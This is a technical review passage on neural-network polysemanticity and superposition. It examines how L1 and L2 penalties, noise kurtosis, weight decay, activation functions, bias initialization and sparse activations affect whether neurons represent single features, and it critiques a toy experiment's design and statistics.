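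The threshold also rises as the smaller weights disappear. It is approximately |wᵢ|²/|wᵢ|₁ as long as the length of wᵢ changes slowly. For (0.8, 0.6), this is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, so the weight of 0.8 grows and the weight of 0.6 shrinks. The process takes a training time of roughly 1/λ. A weaker penalty takes longer but leads to the same result, while a very strong one would remove all the weights at the start.

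An L2 penalty instead of L1 would pull each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so all of a feature's weights would shrink by the same percentage and none would come to dominate the others.

### Why two features can keep the same neuron

Two features may by chance have their largest initial weights on the same neuron. If these weights have the same sign, the two directions have a positive overlap and interference pushes both weights down. At least one of them quickly falls to zero, and that feature has to be represented by another neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the overlap is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so no force separates the features. The neuron ends up with a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for the other.

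Later training doesn't separate the features either. To move to a free neuron, the second feature would have to go from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), for example through (−0.71, 0.71). The L1 penalty rises along the way, so gradient descent doesn't make the move. The penalty that aligned the feature with a neuron therefore also keeps it there, even though an arrangement with separate neurons would be equally good.

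We can estimate how often this happens. With 64 features there are 64 · 63/2 = 2,016 pairs. In a layer of 256 neurons, each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of starting with the same strongest neuron, so we expect about eight such pairs. About half of these pairs have opposite signs, which leaves about four polysemantic neurons, even though the layer has 192 more neurons than features.

The estimated number of polysemantic neurons is roughly n²/(4m) for n features and m neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that this was fairly accurate in experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons for a network with 256 neurons and about 4 for one with 4,096. It relies on the initial weights, and its derivation is only partly rigorous. A collision between weights of the same sign can change which neuron a feature ends up on, and the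 paper has no full theory of how the three forces interact.

Widening the layer is a poor remedy for this kind of polysemanticity, because doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of shared ones. Getting that expected number below one takes more than n²/4 neurons, which is 1,024 for 64 features and 250 billion for a million. Superposition, in contrast, is no longer necessary once there are as many neurons as features. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a remedy that needs fewer neurons: duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training. The copies might then diverge, each taking over one feature.

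### How far the result carries over

The model assumes that two features never occur together, so they can share a neuron without interfering with each other. In a comment on the report, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if each feature appeared independently of the others and with reasonably high probability. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features co-occur very rarely, but that it would be good to measure the effect.

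In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the expected error from sharing was 2p², which is 0.02 when each feature is active a tenth of the time but only 0.0002 when each is active a hundredth of the time. The pressure to separate rare features is therefore weak, though not zero.

In this model, the L1 penalty is the only reason for a feature to align with a neuron. Without it, the hidden layer has no privileged basis, so every feature would generally use every neuron. In the example with 256 neurons, L1 leaves about four that respond to two features, while L2 alone would leave practically all of them responding to many. L1 therefore removes far more polysemanticity than the particular kind it causes, so the work of Lecomte and colleagues is not a good argument for replacing L1 with L2.

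In a related set of toy models, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that too strong an L1 penalty on the activations hurt task performance, while too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons. Language models are not usually trained with an L1 penalty, so their privileged bases mainly come from other sources, such as the activation function. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether these sources produce the same winner-take-all process.

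### What noise does

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. Whether noise favours particular axes depends on its kurtosis.

Suppose each neuron's activation randomly goes up or down by 0.1. A feature on a single neuron is then always off by 0.1. For a feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71), the two errors cancel half the time and add up to 0.14 the other half. The variance is 0.01 in both cases, so squared error alone would not favour either direction. But a ReLU with a suitable margin could block every error of 0.1 and still let through some errors of 0.14, which would favour the feature on a single neuron.

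This noise has a kurtosis of 1, compared with 3 for normal noise. Noise with a kurtosis above 3 has the opposite effect, because using several neurons averages out the rare, large errors. Independent normal noise of equal variance has the same distribution along every direction, so it doesn't favour any axes. In general, if a feature has direction w with length 1, and each neuron has independent noise with kurtosis k, the error in reading the feature has a kurtosis of

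3 + (k − 3) Σᵢ wᵢ⁴

The sum is 1 for a feature on one neuron and 1/2 for a feature that uses two neurons equally. So low-kurtosis noise can push each feature towards one neuron, as an L1 penalty does. It can then leave two features on the same neuron, for the same reason that an L1 penalty can.

Normal noise can still affect which features neurons represent if the layer has a privileged basis for another reason. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, added normal noise to the inputs of a ReLU autoencoder and trained it to reconstruct the clean images. A small disturbance can switch a neuron on or off when it is near its threshold, so training favoured neurons that were far below the threshold on most inputs and well above it when active. The neurons learned negative biases, and many specialized in simple visual patterns such as edges.

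In a network of 10,000 neurons trained with strong noise, only a small number were active on any one input, but every neuron was active on some inputs. With an L1 penalty, many neurons in such networks never respond to anything. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that noisy training might be another way to remove polysemanticity. However, sparse activity does not guarantee this, because a neuron that rarely responds can still respond to two unrelated things.

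### When L2 does separate features

An L2 penalty has no preferred axes, but it can push features into separate neurons when activations cannot be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear representations in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They wanted to explain why many neurons in the brain respond to a single factor, such as an animal's location. Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In an artificial network, a ReLU keeps activations from being negative, and an L2 penalty on the activations stands in for the energy use.

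Let e₁, e₂ and so on be independent factors, each with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Neuron j has the activation

zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ

where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k on the neuron and bⱼ is a constant offset. The offset has to be large enough to keep zⱼ from going below zero even when all the factors take their worst values at once. So it must be at least a Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|.

Whittington and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Its lowest value is −1.4a, so it needs an offset of 1.4a, while a neuron that computes e₁ alone needs an offset of a. The two neurons have the same variance. If the factors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average squared activation is 1/3 + 1.4² = 2.29 for the mixed neuron and 1/3 + 1² = 1.33 for the single-factor neuron.

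The general argument is short. The average squared activation of neuron j is

σ² Σₖ Mⱼₖ² + bⱼ²

The theorem holds the total variance of the layer fixed, so the network can't reduce the penalty by setting all activations to zero. This also fixes the left-hand part of the expression, summed over all neurons, leaving only the offsets to minimise. The smallest possible offset is *a* times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. For a given sum of squared weights, this offset is lowest when only one weight is nonzero. The representation with the lowest penalty therefore has at most one factor per neuron.

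When activations must be non-negative, an L2 penalty on them acts much like an L1 penalty, but on different numbers from the L1 penalty in the model of Lecomte and colleagues. Their penalty adds up the weights of one feature on all the neurons, so it discourages spreading a feature over several neurons. The offset that keeps a neuron's activation non-negative depends on the weights of all the factors on that neuron, so penalizing it discourages combining several factors in one neuron. For example, a neuron that computes e₁ − e₂ needs an offset of 2a. With the same uniform distribution, its average squared activation is 4.67, compared with a total of 2.67 for two neurons that represent the factors separately.

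This argument assumes that the factors are independent, or at least that their extreme values can occur in any combination. If e₂ were always equal to e₁, the mixed neuron above would compute 0.2e₁ and need an offset of only 0.2a. Whittington and colleagues therefore expect correlated factors to share neurons. For example, if objects always appear in the same places, a rat's location and its position relative to an object are not independent, and the theory no longer predicts separate groups of neurons for them.

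A second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and must predict these inputs from its activations. It requires at least as many neurons as factors, so it doesn't apply to superposition. The activations must be non-negative and linear in the factors, the prediction must be linear and exact, and the inputs must mix the factors along orthogonal vectors of equal length. The size of the read-out weights must also be fixed. Otherwise the network could halve its activations, double these weights and make the same predictions with a smaller activation penalty. The published version left out some of these conditions, without which the result fails, and Whittington and colleagues later corrected it.

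The experiments used an L2 penalty on the weights instead of fixing their size. Small linear networks trained on mixtures of six independent factors learned to represent the factors with separate neurons when training penalized negative activations, squared activations and squared weights. Removing any one of these penalties produced mixed neurons, so an L2 penalty on weights alone is not enough. GELU's small negative outputs also break the theory's non-negativity condition, so the theory does not cover a toy experiment that combined GELU with an L2 penalty on the weights.

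Sparsity penalties did not separate the factors in the linear networks, which seems to conflict with the result for L1. The difference probably comes from the data. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, only one feature is active at a time, whereas in the linear networks every factor is nonzero on almost every input. Suppose two factors are uniform between −1 and 1 and activations can be negative. With one neuron for each factor, the total L1 penalty averages 1. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both factors, lowers the average to 0.94. An L1 penalty on the activations can therefore favour mixed neurons when the features are not sparse.

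Non-negativity and L2 penalties also separate factors in some nonlinear networks. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, all layers separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures of them. When Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs, only the later layers did. They suggest that the early layers had to undo the cubing first, because the factors could separate only once the activations were nearly linear in the factors. Language models compute many nonlinear functions of their inputs, so the theorem gives some reason to expect less polysemantic neurons in some layers but not all.

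### Weight decay and the number of features

Developers usually apply L2 to the weights as weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage at each training step. With ordinary gradient descent, this is the same as adding an L2 penalty of matching strength to the loss. The two differ with Adam, the optimizer used to train many current models, because Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink by a smaller percentage than weights with small ones. Decoupled weight decay, used in the AdamW variant, skips this division and shrinks all weights by the same percentage.

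Under Adam, an L2 term in the loss does have preferred axes, because Adam rescales each weight separately. In the extreme case, where a weight gets no gradient from the data, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by its own recent size. This gives steps of roughly constant size, as with L1. An experiment that compares L1 with "L2" under Adam should state which form of L2 it used.

Decoupled weight decay can affect how many features a layer represents, but it does not align them with neurons. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used it to control superposition in a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, where a few features were common and many were rare. With a decay strength γ of 0.1, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, which is weak superposition. For strong superposition, they set γ to −1, which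 in their modified rule pushes the length of each feature direction towards 1. The model then represented nearly all the features, along overlapping directions.

A rough calculation shows why weight decay removes the less important features. The toy model's loss contains the term Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. If we ignore interference, gradient descent on this term lengthens wᵢ at the rate 4Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)|wᵢ|, while weight decay shortens it at the rate γ|wᵢ|. These balance when

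|wᵢ|² = 1 − γ/(4Iᵢ)

A feature with an importance below γ/4 therefore disappears. Rare features disappear first because they contribute little to the average loss. The exact cutoff would be different for the modified AdamW that Liu and colleagues used.

Removing superposition in this way raises the loss. In the weak case, the loss comes almost entirely from the features the model drops, and widening the layer helps only by making room for the next most frequent ones. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and many more features than dimensions, the loss falls with the width m roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by about 13%.

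In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. If a model of width m has many more feature directions than dimensions, some pairs must overlap by at least about 1/√m. Interference contributes the square of the overlap to the loss, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m. Liu and colleagues found this scaling for a wide range of feature frequencies, although the loss fell faster when frequencies dropped very steeply from common to rare features. At the same width, models with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

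They report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and that the models' losses scale with width about as they do in the toy model. These measurements concern the vectors that represent tokens. Those vectors have no activation function and therefore no neurons, so the measurements do not show how polysemantic the MLP neurons are. But if the toy model is a good guide, weight decay strong enough to eliminate superposition would make a language model drop its rarer features, and could also reduce the benefit of making the model wider.

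## A toy experiment with an L2 penalty and a smooth activation

Stanley Ngugi tested an L2 penalty combined with GELU in a small experiment and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to judge the result. He published it in October 2025 as a technical blog post, *Taming Incidental Polysemanticity in Toy Models*, which was not peer reviewed. He concludes that interpretability needs both better training and better decomposition, but the experiment only weakly supports the need for better training.

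### The networks and the measurements

Each network has eight inputs, three hidden layers of 12 neurons and eight outputs. Each input is one feature, so every hidden layer has more neurons than there are features. The features come in groups of three, two and three, and those in the same group tend to occur together. In a typical example, four features are active. The network learns from 1,024 examples to compute products, sines and other nonlinear combinations of the features.

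Ngugi varied the initial weights (random or orthogonal), the noise in the hidden layers (low or high kurtosis), the penalty on the weights (L1 or L2) and the activation function (ReLU or GELU). He trained ten networks with different random seeds in each of eight settings, then trained an SAE with 16 latents on each network's hidden activations. Each latent has a direction in the 12-dimensional activation space, and the SAE rebuilds an activation vector by adding these directions in different amounts.

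Two measures describe how much the directions overlap. One is the mean absolute cosine between pairs of directions, which is 0 if they are all at right angles and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The other, which Ngugi calls interference, is

Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) Iᵢ Iⱼ

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and the weights I are feature importances, falling by 10% from each feature to the next. It is unclear how these importances apply to the latents, since there are 16 latents and only eight features, and an SAE stores its latents in no particular order. The weighting may therefore have little to do with which features matter.

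The first SAEs failed because every latent was zero on every input. Ngugi then weakened the L1 penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001, let small negative values through, added positive biases, standardised the activations and trained for longer. He also designed the data to encourage polysemanticity. These steps are reasonable in exploratory work, but the result needs a new test with the settings fixed in advance.

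### The results

| Setting | Initial weights | Noise kurtosis | Penalty | Activation | Mean absolute cosine | Interference | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | Random | Low | L1 | ReLU | 0.295 | 8.70 | 0.0122 |
| 2 | Orthogonal | Low | L1 | ReLU | 0.284 | 8.11 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | Random | High | L1 | ReLU | 0.306 | 9.11 | 0.0133 |
| 4 | Random | Low | L2 | GELU | 0.263 | 7.14 | 0.0024 |
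| 5 | Orthogonal | Low | L2 | GELU | 0.252 | 6.49 | 0.0020 |
| 6 | Orthogonal | High | L1 | ReLU | 0.285 | 8.30 | 0.0045 |
| 7 | Random | High | L2 | ReLU | 0.284 | 8.35 | 0.0032 |
| 8 | Orthogonal | High | L2 | GELU | 0.249 | 6.37 | 0.0021 |

Ngugi's main comparison is between settings 1 and 4. Replacing L1 and ReLU with L2 and GELU lowered interference by 17.9% and the training error by 80%. The best setting, number 8, had 26.8% less interference than the baseline.

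The SAE's reconstruction error rose by 55% between settings 1 and 4, from 0.93 to 1.44. Ngugi suggests this is because the L2 networks have more features to reconstruct. But the increase may be due to chance, because the error varied widely between seeds. In the baseline, its standard deviation was 0.98, which is larger than its mean.

The size of the error may be a bigger problem. After standardisation each neuron has a variance of 1, so an SAE that always output zero would have an average squared error of about 1 per neuron. It is unclear from the post whether the reported errors are averages per neuron or sums over the 12 neurons. If they are averages, as "mean squared error" usually implies, the typical SAE reconstructed the activations poorly and we can learn little about the network from its directions. If they are sums, the reconstruction was fairly good.

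### Separating the penalty from the activation function

Ngugi attributes the improvement mainly to the L2 penalty, but settings 1 and 4 also differ in the activation function. He ran eight of the 16 possible combinations of four two-option factors. No two of those eight differ only in the activation function, and none combines L1 with GELU.

Only settings 3 and 7 differ in the penalty alone. Between them, interference falls from 9.11 to 8.35, or about 8%, which is less than half the reduction in the main comparison. If the penalty had the same proportional effect there, GELU would account for a further reduction of about 10%. This estimate is rough because the penalty may work differently with GELU or with other noise, but it fits the result in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, where changing only the activation function from ReLU to GELU reduced the sharing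 of dimensions between sparse features.

The evidence for orthogonal initialization is more consistent. Three pairs differ only in the initial weights (1 and 2, 3 and 6, 4 and 5), and orthogonal weights lowered interference by 7–9% in each. High-kurtosis noise had small, inconsistent effects, raising interference by about 5% and 2% in the two L1 pairs and lowering it by about 2% in the L2 pair.

Even the 8% difference may not come from the type of penalty, because the two penalties may have differed in strength. Ngugi gives the L2 strength as a weight decay of 0.0001 but no number for the L1 strength. Using the same number for both would not make them equally strong, because only L2's pull toward zero depends on the size of the weight. For a weight of 0.1, the L1 pull would be ten times as strong as the L2 pull.

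The task errors suggest that L1 constrained the networks more. Setting 3 had about four times the training error of setting 7. Its error on new data was only 14% higher than its training error, compared with 81% in setting 7, as one would expect if L1 kept the network from fitting the training examples closely. Initialization also mattered, since orthogonal weights cut the L1 networks' training error by almost two thirds. Whatever the cause, the compared networks learned the task to different degrees. A network that has learned more of the required combinations may also represent more things, which could change the overlap between SAE directions regardless of the penalty.

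### How strong the statistical evidence is

Ngugi reports t values of 2.1 for the mean absolute cosine and 2.8 for interference in the main comparison, with standardised effect sizes (Cohen's d) of about 1.5 to 1.6. These figures are inconsistent. With ten networks in each group, d equals t multiplied by √(2/10), so the effect sizes should be about 0.9 and 1.25, which are still large. However, he reports a p-value below 0.01 for the t value of 2.8, which with 18 degrees of freedom gives about 0.012. He also made several other comparisons with the same baseline.

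The evidence for the penalty alone is much weaker. Ngugi gives no standard deviations for interference in settings 3 and 7. If they were 17% of the means, as in the baseline, the two settings would differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 60 networks per setting.

### What random directions would give

The mean absolute cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect by chance. Ngugi compared it with random permutations. On the resulting scale, where 0.5 means chance, the baseline networks scored 0.51.

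A separate calculation, which Ngugi did not make, suggests another explanation for the improvement. The cosine z between two random directions in m dimensions has a density proportional to (1 − z²)^((m−3)/2), according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). The average of |z| is therefore

Γ(m/2) / (√π · Γ((m+1)/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. This is 0.235 for 12 dimensions and 0.291 for eight.

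The baseline's mean absolute cosine of 0.295 is close to the value for random directions in eight dimensions. The 0.263 for L2 with GELU falls between the values for nine and ten dimensions, and the best setting's 0.249 is close to the value for 11. The overlap could therefore fall because the activations fill more of the 12 available dimensions, even if the SAE directions are no better organised in any setting. If the features were perfectly separated along eight orthogonal directions and the SAE learned each direction twice, the mean absolute cosine would be only 0.067.

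The activations could plausibly fill more dimensions in setting 4. An L1 penalty can set all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero, and a ReLU neuron can output zero on every input, while GELU outputs are almost never exactly zero. Ngugi's suggestion that L2 networks have more features to reconstruct also fits this explanation. But he doesn't report how many dimensions the activations filled, so the explanation remains untested.

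A stronger L2 penalty sometimes confines a solution to fewer directions instead of spreading it over more. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that the solutions of small networks trained on several tasks needed about 6.3 directions with a weight decay of 0.3 but only about 4.3 with 0.5 or more. These are directions in weight space rather than activation space, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ngugi's, but it is a reason to test several penalty strengths.

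### Overlapping directions and polysemantic neurons

The overlap between SAE directions also depends on how the SAE is set up, even when the activations are the same. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 features whose directions were exactly at right angles, with 11 features active on an average input. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features, but SAEs with 5 or 18 active latents learned mixtures of correlated ones. The average cosine between SAE directions was lowest near the correct number of active latents, which made it a good guide to that number.

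Ngugi's data contain correlated features. On average, four input features were active at a time, while his SAEs had about seven of their 16 latents active. Seven isn't necessarily wrong, because the hidden layers may represent other quantities too. The number of active latents was almost the same in settings 1 and 4, but this makes the comparison fair only if both networks also had the same number of things to represent.

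These measures could not show whether the neurons were polysemantic, even if the SAE were perfect, because both depend only on the angles between directions. Rotating all the activations leaves those angles unchanged but can make every neuron polysemantic.

Ngugi explains the result by arguing that L1 makes a few neurons represent several features, while L2 encourages distributed representations in which many neurons specialise. But distributing a feature over many neurons tends to make them polysemantic, unless no other feature uses them. L2 networks could therefore score better on both measures and still have less readable neurons than L1 networks.

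The experiment also doesn't directly test the winner-take-all process that Lecomte and colleagues described. Their L1 penalty was on the activations, while Ngugi's was on the weights of a deeper network. Their features never occurred together. In Ngugi's data, each feature is active about half the time, so two independent features would occur together on about a quarter of inputs.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* examined neurons directly in toy networks with GELU and weight decay. The share of monosemantic neurons depended strongly on the initial bias and peaked sharply when that bias was near −1. GELU and weight decay were therefore not enough to produce monosemantic neurons without the right initial bias.

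### Comparison with ordinary transformers

Ngugi recommends L2 penalties and smooth activation functions for models that researchers plan to interpret. Many transformer developers already use both. GELU and its relatives are standard, and Liu and colleagues note that weight decay is common in language models, mainly to keep training stable. Yet such models remain polysemantic. In the SoLU experiments, for example, evaluators could interpret only about a third of the neurons in the GELU baselines.

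The two changes may still help. Language models probably have far more features than neurons, whereas Ngugi studied networks with more neurons than features, and language models trained without GELU or weight decay might be even more polysemantic. The form of the penalty may also differ, because Ngugi used Adam, while developers train many language models with AdamW. But recommending weight decay and a smooth activation function is of little use to developers who already use both.

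The loss function may also help explain why weight decay does less in language models than in toy models. Liu and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss, encourages a model to give even unimportant tokens a nonzero vector that points away from the others. The squared-error loss used in most toy models, including Ngugi's, doesn't have this effect.

### What a decisive test would need

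Ngugi acknowledges that the data are synthetic, the networks have unusually large spare capacity and the importance weights are arbitrary. He used a basic SAE and did not check whether people found its latents any clearer. He does not claim that L1 is always bad or that the result applies to language models. He proposes varying the penalty strength and testing whether the SAE recovers known features.

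A decisive toy experiment would train networks with every combination of penalty (none, L1 or L2) and activation function (ReLU or GELU), over a range of penalty strengths, and compare networks with similar task errors. Because the experimenter controls the inputs, they could measure polysemanticity without an SAE by switching each feature on and off in different contexts and recording which neurons respond. They should also report how many dimensions the activations fill. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that the features SAEs learn can vary substantially with the random seed and training choices, so any SAE measurements would need several SAEs per network.

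The same comparison in a small language model would be more informative but harder to score, because nobody knows the true features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to words with several meanings. For the neurons these scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and money may be detecting the word itself, so a test would have to separate such neurons from those that respond to unrelated words.

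## Sparse activations, biases and wider layers

Penalties and activation functions only indirectly influence how neurons divide up the features. Developers can also keep only the few most active neurons in a layer, start training with strongly negative biases, or add neurons. Each of these has reduced polysemanticity in small networks. However, adding neurons requires more computation, and Anthropic has argued that sparse activations alone cannot make a language model fully monosemantic.

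### How the starting bias selects a solution

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger studied networks that could solve the same task equally well with monosemantic or polysemantic neurons. Each of the 512 features they generated was active on one input in 64, with a random value between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, which were the network's input. In the main task, a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons had to recover all 512 features. The input was therefore in superposition, but the hidden layer had two neurons for every feature. In a second task, the network had to produce a different random compression of the features, and in a third it had to compute the absolute differences between two sets of feature values.

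To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, they switched on each feature alone at full strength and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its positive responses to all 512 features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

In the main task, networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively believe that these networks are separate solutions with no path of equal loss between them. If there were such a path, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept changing after the loss levelled off, but it did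 not.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron's weights match the direction of one feature, and all feature directions have length 1. If a different feature is active alone at full strength, the neuron's input is the cosine between the two directions. In 64 dimensions, the typical size of a random cosine is 1/√64, or 0.125, and half of them are positive. Without a bias, the neuron responds with 1 to its own feature and with about 0.1 to each of roughly 255 others, so its ratio is only about 0.04. A bias of −0.4 reduces the response to its own feature to 0.6 but blocks nearly all the others, because fewer than one in a thousand random cosines is above 0.4. This raises the ratio to about 1.

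Blocking weak inputs also makes the network more accurate. When eight other features are active, their combined interference is typically about 0.2, so a weak input is more likely to be interference than the real feature. In the trained networks, the monosemantic neurons began to respond when their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, there was less interference to block, and the threshold fell to about 0.3.

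Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer the training. They started the biases at around −1, low enough to keep every neuron inactive. Inactive ReLU neurons get no gradient, so training would have stalled. To prevent this, they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Presumably, the first inputs to activate a neuron were those that matched its weights unusually well, so it started by learning from a few features instead of many.

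With this method, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and the loss was about the same as with ordinary training. The results were about as good as those of the best network trained with an L1 penalty on the activations. The penalty changes which solutions have the lowest loss, while the starting bias only changes which solution training reaches, so developers could combine the two methods.

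Some polysemantic neurons remained: 33 in networks with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64 and 130 with 128. Together, they computed a nearly linear function that slightly raised each feature's output in proportion to its input. This improved the estimates because the monosemantic neurons ignored weak inputs, some of which were real features. Jermyn and colleagues could explain what the group did even though each of its neurons responded to many features.

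### Where the method stops working

The finding that monosemanticity does not hurt performance depends on sparse inputs. Monosemantic neurons were most common when about 16 of the 512 features were active at a time. There were almost none when about 128 were active, which is twice the number of input dimensions. The network learned extremely rare features so slowly that the biases had mostly decayed before it could use them, so it needed slower decay and longer training.

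In the absolute-value task, the networks needed a high learning rate or slow bias decay, as well as a negative starting bias, to become monosemantic, probably because the task took longer to learn. Jermyn and colleagues therefore call their method somewhat fragile, and suggest a penalty that keeps pulling biases towards a negative value. The more monosemantic networks did, however, have a lower loss in this task.

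### The cost of more neurons

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. Adding neurons reduced the loss until there was about one per feature. After that the loss barely changed, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising.

Compared with ordinary training, the negative starting bias made no visible difference to the loss with 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly with 256, 384 or 512, and lowered it with more than 512. So in some networks with too few neurons for all the features, monosemanticity did come with a slightly higher loss, as one would expect if sharing neurons helps a network cope with the shortage.

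Wider layers need more computation. In the main task, each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so a layer of 1,024 neurons needs about 590,000 multiplications per input, twice as many as a layer of 512. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that narrower dense networks did better for the same amount of computation. Training methods that choose which weights to keep may do better than random removal.

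Wider layers also helped in chess models, where Yang and colleagues found that widening only the MLP improved coverage more efficiently than enlarging the whole model. Coverage measures how well the best neuron for each board property detects that property. A model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP scored 0.53, while a model with 2,048 neurons and an SAE with 4,096 latents scored 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. These scores come from a preliminary study and are higher than those in the main comparison, so they are best compared with each other. Part of the gain may come from the measure, because a wider layer has more candidates for the best neuron.

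### Why a neuron can be polysemantic when it is the only one active

The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' models stayed polysemantic even without superposition, and they give a small example to explain why. The example helped persuade them that sparse activations were not enough to prevent polysemanticity. Allowing only one neuron to be active at a time should be enough if interference is the cause, because there is no other neuron's output for its output to overlap with.

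Suppose a text always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. The model predicts that token from a single neuron, which is either on or off. Language models normally train on cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss on those texts. On the other three quarters, it can only give each remaining token a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is 3/4 · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the options to two tokens and give each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower average loss.

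Both neurons have the same loss if we instead use squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right token and 0 for the others).

| The neuron is on for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 3/4 · 2/3 = 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The same tie occurs with any number n of equally common features. The squared error is 1 − 2/n however many of them share the neuron, as long as the neuron is on for at least one and off for at least one. But cross-entropy is lowest when the neuron is on half the time. With 100 features, a neuron for one feature reduces the cross-entropy by about 0.06, while a neuron shared by 50 reduces it by 0.69. Since most features of language are rare, the incentive to share can be large.

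Jermyn and colleagues trained their toy networks on squared error, so their finding of no drop in performance may not carry over to language models, which are trained on cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues also distinguish between the two losses, and note that squared error can favour monosemantic neurons when some features matter more than others.

The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the model could use one each for A, B and C, leave all three off for D, and reach zero loss. The shortage becomes more severe when few neurons can be active. A layer of 1,000 on-off neurons can distinguish only 1,000 cases if exactly one is active, but 499,500 if exactly two are. Very sparse activations therefore remove interference but leave each neuron with more to represent. This may be one reason the sparsest activations did not always give the best coverage in the chess models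 of Yang and colleagues.

### Limiting active neurons in a small language model

*Training for Interpretability*, an essay on the Substack hisku that was not peer reviewed, compares several methods in a six-layer language model with about 30 million parameters. The model was trained with a cross-entropy loss on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One version set all but the strongest 10% of neurons in each layer to zero. Other versions penalized the L1 norm of the activations, correlations between neurons, or neurons that responded to many kinds of context.

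The polysemanticity score is the entropy of a neuron's activity across categories of context. It is high if the neuron responds equally to all categories and low if it responds mainly to one. Perplexity measures performance. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The author also looked at the ten strongest examples for each of 20 random neurons in most versions.

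| Training method | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Inspected neurons rated monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.8 | – | 5 of 20 |
| Strongest 10% of neurons | 20.5 | −30% | 9 of 20 |
| Penalty on mixed responses | 20.3 | −20% | 7 of 20 |
| L1 penalty on activations | 22.8 | −5% | Not reported |
| Penalty on correlations | 21.3 | +15% | 4 of 20 |

Most of these figures are approximate. The 10% limit reduced polysemanticity the most and raised perplexity by only 3.5%. The proposed explanation is that neurons compete for a place in the top 10%, and one that responds weakly in many contexts rarely gets in, so training favors neurons that respond strongly in a few.

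About 35% of the neurons in this version were never active on the validation data, which makes the 30% improvement hard to interpret. It is unclear whether the average score includes them. If it counts each of them as zero, they could account for the entire reduction, and the remaining neurons might be no more selective than before. The manual ratings suggest a real improvement, but the difference of four neurons is only about 1.4 standard errors, and each setting was trained only once.

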